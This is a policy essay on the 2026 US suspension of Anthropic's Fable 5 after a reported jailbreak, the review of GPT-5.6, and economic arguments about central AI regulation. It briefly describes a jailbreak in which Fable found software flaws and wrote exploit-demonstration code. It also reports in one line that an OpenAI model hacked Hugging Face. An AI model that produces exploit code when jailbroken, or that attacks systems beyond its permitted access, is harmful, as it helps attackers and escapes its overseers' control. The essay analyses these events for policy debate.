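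Officials also gave different reasons in the letter and in conversation. The letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, while in conversation officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The two reasons are compatible, since a broken safeguard would help a foreign intelligence service as well as a criminal. But Lutnick did not explain which military uses Fable made possible, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

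The jailbreak looks fairly mild on the public evidence. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what more skilled attackers might have achieved with the same jailbreak. On that question the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic, which had an interest in making Fable available again.

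Anthropic obeyed the order but objected publicly. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide on restoring access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary, so it would be hard to justify not answering by the need to hide weaknesses from attackers.

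The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, had asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive. Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, asked who outside the AI companies would have standing, meaning enough of a personal stake for a court to hear the case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ball's view that the courts would eventually decide these issues and that the most important questions concern free speech.

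### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. In his letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July. An official told Axios that various agency heads had gradually approved the changes.

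By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers and significant computing power. Outsiders cannot tell which of these the officials required. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. This suggests that the negotiations covered more than one flaw, though it does not show that he made the commitment a condition.

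Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the process at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That may be correct, but the four House members had asked instead about the consultation between agencies and the public notice that, on their reading of the 2018 Act, must come before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

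Kessler's claim about the evaluation is hard to check. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of other parts of the department, and named CAISI. CAISI's findings might show whether government scientists thought Fable was dangerous, but the centre no longer publishes them. The main public account of their view comes from Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, either the officials overrode their own experts or they were worried about something the experts had not assessed.

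### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

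This decision is even less documented than the one about Anthropic. In its explanation of the delay, OpenAI names no official, legal power or particular danger. The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks. It did complain, and Axios reports that it called the government's reviews unsustainable.

Its customers had even weaker grounds for a legal challenge. Legion could sue over Fable because there was an official letter to challenge. A business waiting for GPT-5.6 would have faced only a company's choice about when to sell its own product. By making a request instead of issuing an order, the government avoided stretching export law further and left a court with very little to review.

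The burden on OpenAI was small. The company had approval after twelve days, and its chosen partners could use the model in the meantime. If every review went this way, many developers might prefer it to a licensing statute with forms and waiting periods, but they would be relying on the officials to stay reasonable.

### The secret framework

The administration declined to publish the voluntary framework after agencies finished it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before launch.

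The order does not require this secrecy. Trump asked for a classified benchmark, not a classified framework, which is essentially a procedure for developers to follow. Officials could publish the steps, the deadlines and the name of the person who decides while keeping the hacking tests secret. The order told agencies to design the framework with developers, so the largest companies presumably know a lot about it. Start-ups approaching the threshold and voters trying to judge the policy have much less information.

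Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, gives two examples of what such secrecy could hide. Before an election, officials might make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president might also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner presents both as hypothetical and offers no evidence that either has happened. The worries are still reasonable, because the public would have no reliable way to find out if either did happen.

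### Who runs the testing centre

The Associated Press reports that the testing centre's director lost the job in April within days of getting it. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also been acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

White House officials gradually became involved in running the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, to manage it jointly, according to a Commerce official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination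 problems with the Commerce Department, and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former government officials, the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The two sources asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. An informal reporting line is harder for Congress to examine than a formal transfer, because there may be no record of who instructs whom.

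Supporters argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, because in June officials had only hours to decide what to do about Fable, and testers in the same building might have helped them understand the jailbreak better. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The Associated Press reports no case of this, but the people who decide on releases would now also supervise the people who supply the evidence. As long as the centre publishes nothing, a disagreement between them would probably stay private.

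The administration also relies heavily on the companies themselves. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but did not explain how the government would check that they were doing it.

### The argument over de facto licensing

The critics argue that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order says. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licence. But the government has shown that it is able and willing to remove a model from the market, so developers will wait for approval even when it is not formally required. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* likewise describes the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as a de facto licensing scheme.

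The weak point in this argument is how developers would know that refusing a request brings punishment, because one use of export controls, on a doubtful legal basis, does not clearly establish a rule. Kessler partly filled this gap when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway. The administration's own account of 12 June also helps the critics. If officials did spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then a developer refused a request and received a compulsory order the same day.

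The government can reply that the danger was new and no existing law was designed for it. Anthropic itself said that Mythos-class models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable had been public for only two days when the warnings arrived, and writing a regulation would have taken months. Publishing the details of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. A voluntary framework also spares most developers any new obligation. Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

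These are good reasons for some of what the government did. The need for speed can justify acting within hours on incomplete information, but it does not explain why the rules were still secret in October. The danger of exposing weaknesses justifies withholding the Amazon report, but not the standard officials used to judge it. The claim that the system is voluntary is the hardest to defend after Kessler's answer.

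The objections have come from several political directions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to grant that power and to provide for disclosure and access to the courts. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that parts of the industry that had backed Trump for his hands-off approach were longing for the kind of regulation they had under Biden.

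Many of these critics complained that nobody could say what a developer had to do to be approved. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government for weeks, and may have had official clearance, yet lost its models over a flaw that it considered minor. The four House members asked for the criteria for lifting the controls and for granting a licence. When the first restrictions ended, Axios observed that it was still unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't budget for compliance, plan a launch, or show that officials have treated it worse than a competitor.

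A usable standard would have to set a threshold for how serious a jailbreak can be, because Anthropic is probably right that no model resists all of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials could publish thresholds on this scale without revealing any particular weakness. But Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the companies under review would be writing much of the test. The government would need its own testers who could tell whether the scores were too lenient.

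### What the evidence shows about motives

The administration may have been punishing Anthropic. It had already retaliated against the company over military uses of AI, and only Anthropic received a compulsory order, even though its competitors' models could reproduce what Amazon had found. Given this history, the Center for American Progress sees little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

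Other facts count against retaliation as the explanation. Bessent had been trying to restore contact between Anthropic and the White House, and the alarm came from outside the government. Lutnick lifted the controls after eighteen days, though a sustained campaign could have lasted much longer. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. Leicht's *Locked Down* calls the government's moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and describes them as mad scrambles.

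Haste and fear seem to explain the events of 11 and 12 June at least as well as revenge does, though people who already distrust a company may also be quicker to believe the worst about its product. The secrecy after August is harder to explain by haste, because the emergency was over by then and officials had had time to write things down. They may have wanted to protect security, keep their freedom of action or avoid criticism, but nothing they have published shows which.

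The most useful missing evidence is the answer to the House members' question about other companies' models. If officials tried the Amazon technique on those models in June and found that only Fable gave dangerous help, the order against Anthropic was at least even-handed. If they never tested the others, they could not have known whether Fable was the most dangerous model or only the one Jassy had mentioned on the phone.

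## Whether a central authority would want the right policy

Outsiders still cannot tell what Trump's officials wanted from their review of frontier models. But it is possible to ask in advance which policies the pressures of public office tend to favour. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that they favour bad ones. His argument has three premises:

1. Private incentives in AI are flawed, because companies don't pay for most of the harm they might do and competition pushes them to hurry.
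2. Flawed private incentives justify central control only if the authority would reliably improve on them.
3. Governments favour the short term, military advantage and small, well-organised groups.

Tabarrok concludes that noticing the danger from AI companies is not enough to justify giving government more power over AI.

### Private and public incentives

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that private incentives are flawed, but people disagree about how short-sighted companies are. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay asked why anyone would entrust the risk of extinction to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms look further ahead than that, because the price of an asset depends on what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the farm's sale price. A politician whose last term is ending has no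 such asset to sell, and so lacks this incentive to protect the future.

This is a good argument about soil, but the price of a farm reflects only damage to the farm, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no part of the company. The commenter also thought the argument implied that democracy is pointless, because elected officials who cared only about themselves would simply obey the highest bidder. Yet voters do sometimes choose representatives for how they will handle issues that outlast a term of office.

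Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change for similar reasons. He also expects them to want AI for their armed forces, whatever they forbid companies to do. His precedent is nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly, holding back civilian nuclear power, while racing each other to build weapons.

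To show the influence of organised groups, he points to the US Senate's 2023 hearings on AI. Senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

The House members' questions about the order against Anthropic showed that those hearings are now a poor guide to what politicians understand. The order only partly fits Tabarrok's account. Officials justified it by the danger from foreign military intelligence, but it also kept a leading American developer's best models off the market. Neither a desire for military advantage nor deference to the industry would obviously have led to that decision.

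### The National Environmental Policy Act

Campaigners for AI safety could answer that their purpose is to change what governments want. Tabarrok replies that even a very successful campaign can backfire. His main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The law was a triumph for the environmental movement, and it restricts the federal government more tightly than it restricts anyone else.

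Tabarrok says the law has since become a barrier to clean energy. It has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. The paperwork is also a much heavier burden for Terraform Industries, a young clean-fuel company, than for Shell. He thinks AI safety campaigners should expect something similar, because many of them want government to approve models much as it approves construction.

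The same mechanism could operate in AI. A law might require official approval for every powerful model. Companies and professions would then ask for exemptions, and those with the best lobbyists would get them. After some years the full procedure would apply mainly to newcomers, who may not be the most dangerous developers.

Tabarrok's example shows that this can happen, but not that the environmental law has done more harm than good. To show that, he would have to count the damaging projects that agencies stopped or improved because of the law, which he doesn't do.

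### Public choice theory

Tabarrok's argument belongs to public choice, a tradition that uses the tools of economics to study politics. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan (not the Buchanan who wrote with Keohane on legitimacy) and Gordon Tullock published one of its founding works, *The Calculus of Consent*. It treats government as machinery through which individuals act together. On this view, a government has no wishes of its own, so explaining a policy means asking which people wanted it, what they knew and what they stood to gain.

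Public choice economists assume that people have the same mixture of motives in government as in business. An introduction to the subject on Econlib, an economics website, stresses that this does not mean everyone is selfish. Officials often have real public purposes, as many business people do. But moving from an AI company to an agency does not make an engineer a better person, so if she behaves differently there, it is probably because the agency rewards different things.

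The theory also explains why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would bring five companies $200 million each and cost 300 million people $5 each. The public would lose $1.5 billion and the companies would gain $1 billion. Each company could still sensibly spend millions lobbying for the rule, while most citizens would never hear of it and hardly any would give up an afternoon to save $5.

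By this reasoning, officials are prone to two opposite mistakes about AI. They may do too little to prevent a catastrophe, because its possible victims are spread across the world and many have not been born. They may also be too willing to block a useful model when an organised profession objects to it, because the patients whom a future medicine would help are scattered too and do not know what they might lose.

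In the most famous application to regulation, the 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He thought established firms often prefer rules to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy, whereas rules can keep newcomers out. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, though the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since the board's creation in 1938.

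Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were starting to lose freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds if a lorry served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits tended to be looser where railways carried freight over long distances, on which lorries were less of a threat. They also tended to be looser where more farmers owned lorries and where the roads were better. Road quality is a public-interest reason for setting a limit, so Stigler's own statistics don't suggest that lobbying explained everything.

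An anniversary essay in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that the theory is influential but overstated. Within about ten years of the article, the United States had abolished much of its airline and lorry regulation, which, according to the theory, established firms had acquired for their own benefit. Congress had also passed environmental and consumer laws that many businesses opposed. The essay still credits Stigler with showing that it is naive to explain regulation by the public interest alone.

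The economist Sam Peltzman takes the milder view that a safety rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, 2022). Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective is an example, because big companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. A licensing law for AI could likewise make models safer while protecting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from new competitors. Evidence that a rule helps the leading companies is therefore a reason to examine it closely, but does not show that the rule is bad.

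### The comparison with real alternatives

The premise that central control must improve on private incentives calls for a fair comparison between the two. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, in which people reject an existing arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one. Conversable Economist (2021) quotes his alternative, which is to compare arrangements that could really exist and choose the one likely to come closest to the ideal. People who take the nirvana approach are prone to assume that an untried arrangement will work better, cost nothing, or involve people who behave better than people usually do.

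Demsetz was criticising economists who find a fault in a market and call for government to correct it, but his point applies equally to someone who finds a fault in government and concludes that companies should be left alone. Tabarrok shows that governments fall short of an ideal regulator. To justify rejecting central control, he would also have to show that governments would do worse than the companies, and he offers much less evidence for that.

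Several of his readers made related objections. One, tlevin, replied that Tabarrok's argument supports the claim that governments will regulate AI badly by default, but not the claim that campaigning for a particular rule does harm. To support the second claim, tlevin said, Tabarrok would need to show that failures like the environmental law are more common, or more like AI, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Tabarrok answered that even careful advocacy has side effects, because people can use the fear it creates to promote quite different laws.

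Another reader pointed out that governments will have AI policies whatever safety campaigners do. When Germany invested in solar research in the early 2000s, the people who argued for it did not have to support the country's restrictions on nuclear power. Their only choice was between a flawed energy policy with solar research and the same policy without it. Tabarrok accepted this as a fair point. The point seems even more relevant after 2026, because the United States now restricts models in practice and campaigners can only influence how it does so.

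The philosopher David Mathers objected that government regulation of AI and military use of AI need not increase together. A government can leave companies alone and still spend heavily on autonomous weapons. Rules that slow commercial research might also slow military uses, which often depend on it. This objection works fairly well for a licensing body, but Tabarrok's worry is much harder to dismiss for a national development project, which would give the government direct control of the most advanced models.

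Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with Tabarrok that regulation often goes wrong, but thought that worlds without it were "even more doomed". He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who would otherwise probably die. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this way of arguing and thought strong regulation had a significant chance of leading to totalitarian rule, or of handing AI safety work to governments that would do it worse than companies.

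Much of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be without regulation. Suppose an authority would halve the risk of catastrophe from AI but add a risk of 10 percentage points through tyranny or incompetence. If the original risk is 80 per cent, the authority lowers the total to about 50 per cent. If the original risk is 10 per cent, the authority raises it to about 15 per cent. Two people who agree about what governments are like could therefore still disagree about whether to create the authority.

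### Which past cases resemble AI

The bans on leaded petrol and CFCs are good evidence that governments sometimes want, and get, the right policy. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell steeply as refiners took the lead out of petrol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Several things made those bans easier than restraining AI would be. An inspector could test petrol for lead, and doctors could measure the harm in children's blood. Neither ban required governments to give up a weapon, and substitutes were available, so people could keep driving cars and using refrigerators. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support limits and stood to sell the replacements.

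Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that only a few companies make it. But it has no safer substitute, armed forces want it, and its worst harms are forecasts that experts disagree about. AI is closer to nuclear technology in its military value. That supports Tabarrok's fear of an arms race. However, the governments that raced to build nuclear weapons also negotiated a treaty to limit their spread, and only nine states have them today.

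The form of a rule may matter as much as the technology. A limit on training compute, like a limit on lead, is a number that someone can check, so an official who wanted to favour one company would have to break the rule openly. A licence that depends on whether a flaw in a model's safeguards is serious is more like an environmental review, which leaves room for argument at every step. Poor motives should therefore do less damage under simple, measurable rules, though such a rule can still be bad if officials do not know where to set the number.

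Kokotajlo reasons similarly about a pause in AI development. He thinks some other proposals are better in principle and easier to achieve, but also easier to corrupt. A pause that applied to everyone would leave the largest companies fewer exceptions to lobby for.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of central control often warn of regulatory capture, but the term should be defined more narrowly than it usually is. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, apply it only when a policy goes against the public interest because of the industry's influence on policymakers.

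Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy. It becomes capture only if it succeeds at the public's expense, and it sometimes gives officials accurate information they need. Political pressure comes from elected leaders and their staff, as when the White House increased its control over the American testing centre. A president could press a regulator to be softer or harsher on the industry, with or without the industry's help.

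The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, is a clear historical case of inspectors failing to do their job while taking favours from the companies they inspected. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon platform killed eleven workers and started a vast oil spill. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that, according to federal investigators, the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from companies it regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. These findings don't prove that an honest agency would have prevented the explosion.

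The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones. The old agency had both collected revenue from drilling and policed drilling safety, so it had a financial reason to want more drilling. Congress had dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An AI authority that had to keep its country ahead of rivals and also decide when a model was too dangerous would have the same conflict.

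Companies can capture a regulator without giving it gifts. In one of the invented stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an agency set up to prevent AI from causing human extinction approves huge training runs by leading AI companies and military contractors, but refuses computing power for a harmless safety experiment at a small organisation. Nobody has bribed the agency's staff, but they have dealt with large organisations for years and designed the agency's forms for the requests those organisations make. The story isn't evidence, but it describes a plausible way for a rule to drift from its purpose.

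### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues tried to find out how the industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American and a few were European. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Kevin Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most. These were the most common answers:

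| Channel of influence | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing only favourable information | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

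Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the danger Stigler emphasised. One of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost alone keeps most competitors out. This suggests that, at least when it comes to industry influence, the public might worry more about a weak central authority than an overbearing one.

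The counts show which channels these experts thought important, not how often each one worked. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had already captured American AI policy. They also named fourteen goals for regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness, so they might not have agreed on which outcomes went against the public interest.

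In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little support for one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But public comments leave out private meetings and dinners, which many of Wei's interviewees considered important.

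Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, most often claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get round existing law. The articles covered negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three AI summits, where one would expect a lot of lobbying. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. By Wei's definition, a company's claim that regulation stifles innovation counts as capture only if it leads officials to adopt a harmful policy.

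These studies give good evidence that AI companies try hard to influence policy, but little evidence of how often they succeed at the public's expense. Amazon and other companies reached senior officials about Fable quickly, which shows remarkable access, but their warnings may have been sincere.

Groups other than AI companies also have an interest in the outcome. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies among those whose income AI may threaten. A profession might, for example, seek a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball fears that a central regulator would become a chokepoint where any of these groups could hold up the technology, since a group may need to win its argument only once under a single authority rather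 than with each of many regulators.

Ball proposes that legislatures settle such conflicts and that government-authorised private bodies compete to certify developers' safety practices. But legislators hear from the same lobbyists, and private regulators have conflicts of interest too. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which also favours private regulators, warns that they might help AI companies, which pay them, to cheat on the government's goals. Demsetz's advice applies here as well, because both a captured agency and a compliant private inspector are realistic possibilities.

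### How good an authority would have to be

An authority that was right slightly more often than wrong could still do harm on average. Suppose a good policy is worth +10 to society, a bad one −15, and doing nothing zero. If p is the chance that a policy is good, the average result of acting is 10p − 15(1 − p), or 25p − 15, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.6. The authority would therefore have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time to be better than doing nothing.

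If courts, auditors or legislators check each policy before it takes effect, and stop half of the bad policies and a tenth of the good ones, the average result becomes 9p − 7.5(1 − p), or 16.5p − 7.5. This is above zero when p is more than about 0.45, so with these checks an authority that was wrong slightly more often than right could still be worth having.

| Chance that a policy is good | Average result without checks | Average result with checks |
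|---|---|---|
| 40% | −5.0 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −2.5 | +0.75 |
| 60% | 0 | +2.4 |
| 80% | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| 90% | +7.5 | +7.35 |

The checks help most when the authority is least reliable. They do more harm than good only when it is right more than about 88 per cent of the time, because the good policies lost then matter more than the few bad ones stopped. People who trust an authority and people who distrust it can therefore agree that checks are worthwhile, unless the trust is very great.

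The calculation assumes that leaving developers alone does no harm, which supporters of central control deny. If leaving them alone has a value of −5 for society, an authority without checks needs to be right only 40 per cent of the time, provided that even a bad policy removes the original danger. If a bad policy leaves the danger in place and adds its own harm, for a total of −20, the authority must be right half the time. The checks lower these two figures to about 27 and 36 per cent.

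Real policies also vary in value far more than +10 and −15 suggest. A foolish reporting rule wastes some money, whereas a decision that leads to a catastrophe or a dictatorship could outweigh every good policy the authority ever made. Checks take time, and a good policy may be worth nothing if it comes after a model's release. A good policy should also be more likely when it sets a limit that inspectors can measure than when it grants an open-ended power to refuse permission.

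The most doubtful assumption is that the checks work equally well whoever runs the authority. A company that has captured a regulator may also influence the legislators who supervise that regulator, and a president who appoints the officials may also appoint their auditors. If the checks stopped only a tenth of the bad policies and a tenth of the good ones, the original authority would have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time, the same as with no checks.

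## Whether a central authority would know the right policy

Officials who want the right policy still have to work out what it is. To decide sensibly on a frontier model, they would need to know what it can do, how well its safeguards work, who might misuse it and what people would lose by waiting for it. Different people know different parts of this, and some of it is still unknown.

### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

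The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of this problem in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", his 1945 essay against central planning of the economy. He pointed out that much useful knowledge is not scientific, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessel is about to sail half-empty or an estate agent's knowledge of which house will soon be for sale. This knowledge is spread across millions of people and goes out of date quickly, so no planner could collect it in time.

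Hayek argued that prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

The claim that knowledge is scattered applies fairly well to AI. A hospital's technicians know which of its systems an attacker could bring down, and teachers know how their pupils use chatbots. But prices don't combine what people know about safety. The price of a model reflects what customers will pay and what the developer spends, but not most of the harm to other people. So a market without safety rules would not reveal how safe models should be.

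Hayek also made an exception for scientific knowledge. He accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best of it, though someone would still have to choose them. Whether a training method makes models deceptive is closer to a scientific question than to one about half-empty ships. His essay is therefore a stronger objection to an authority that decides who may use AI, and for what, than to one that sets safety standards.

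In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes a different obstacle: a few companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models and keep it secret. Regulators can learn about a car by buying one and crashing it, or about a new device by reading its patent, but they can't afford to train their own copy of a frontier model. Testing a company's model over the internet gives an incomplete picture, partly because the company may change the model afterwards.

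Knowledge that a few companies hold is at least easier to collect than knowledge scattered among millions of people. Hadfield proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose the compute and data they used, the tests they ran and the dangers they knew about. Developers would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending its registration.

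A register would give officials the information developers have, but the developers don't fully understand their models either. An authority could read every document and still not know which experts to believe. Hadfield notes that of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI might threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the idea.

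Some official ignorance has more ordinary causes. Ball argues that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress often fails to fund them. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls on AI chips and that later restricted Anthropic's models. In 2025 it was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems, although both parties supported its work. He concedes that the American and British testing institutes had hired able people. A legislature could therefore fix this part of the problem.

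### Vague fears and changing technology

Sceptics of strong AI regulation also argue that regulation has tended to work best when regulators can examine something that has already gone wrong and the technology changes little from year to year. The officials who first required seat belts could study thousands of crashes, and the next year's cars were not very different. Regulators do worse when they respond to a broad fear of something that has not happened, in a field where current rules may block later improvements, and this seems to be the case with the fear that AI will escape human control.

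The sceptics expect such rules to spread, too. As AI gets cheaper, more companies and countries can build a model with any given level of capability. An authority trying to control all such models would have to monitor more developers each year, and eventually more kinds of chip. There is no clear boundary between AI and other software, and many agencies have expanded their powers even when technology and public opinion had changed little. An authority could avoid some of this by regulating only the most capable models at any time. But if it held back the leading developers, others would catch up and the rules would apply to them as well.

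Their last argument is that people learn to control things mostly by building them and watching what goes wrong. A long ban on powerful models would prevent people from studying them. If it stayed in place until regulators stopped worrying, it could last for decades.

The charge of vagueness has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face and gave regulators a concrete failure to examine. They have nothing comparable for human extinction. The argument about learning is strong against a ban on all research, but much weaker against a licensing system that lets developers test models in secure conditions before release. A slower pace might also reduce risk without any new discovery, if rushed developers are skipping precautions they already know about.

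Supporters of early regulation have a more basic reply, that nobody can learn from some errors afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict rule would cost society 50 over ten years, and that without it there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident. If the accident would cost 40 and officials could then correct the rule, waiting has an expected cost of only 8, so it is better to wait and learn. If the accident would cost 1,000 and nobody could undo it, waiting has an expected cost of 200, so the strict rule is worth having from the start.

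This reply shows that learning by experience has limits, but not that it would fail for AI. If the chance of the irreversible accident were 2 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would be 20, and waiting would again be the better choice. Experts' estimates of AI's risks differ by more than enough to change which choice is better, so the authority would have to decide with the same poor knowledge that made learning attractive.

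### Thresholds of training compute

Compute thresholds show how technical change can make a reasonable rule outdated. Legislators who choose a threshold such as 10^26 operations assume that a model's capabilities depend mainly on its training compute. In 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Developers make such a model by further training an existing language model with rewards for good answers. Ball reports that many thresholds written before then would not have covered reasoning models, although these were plainly at the frontier.

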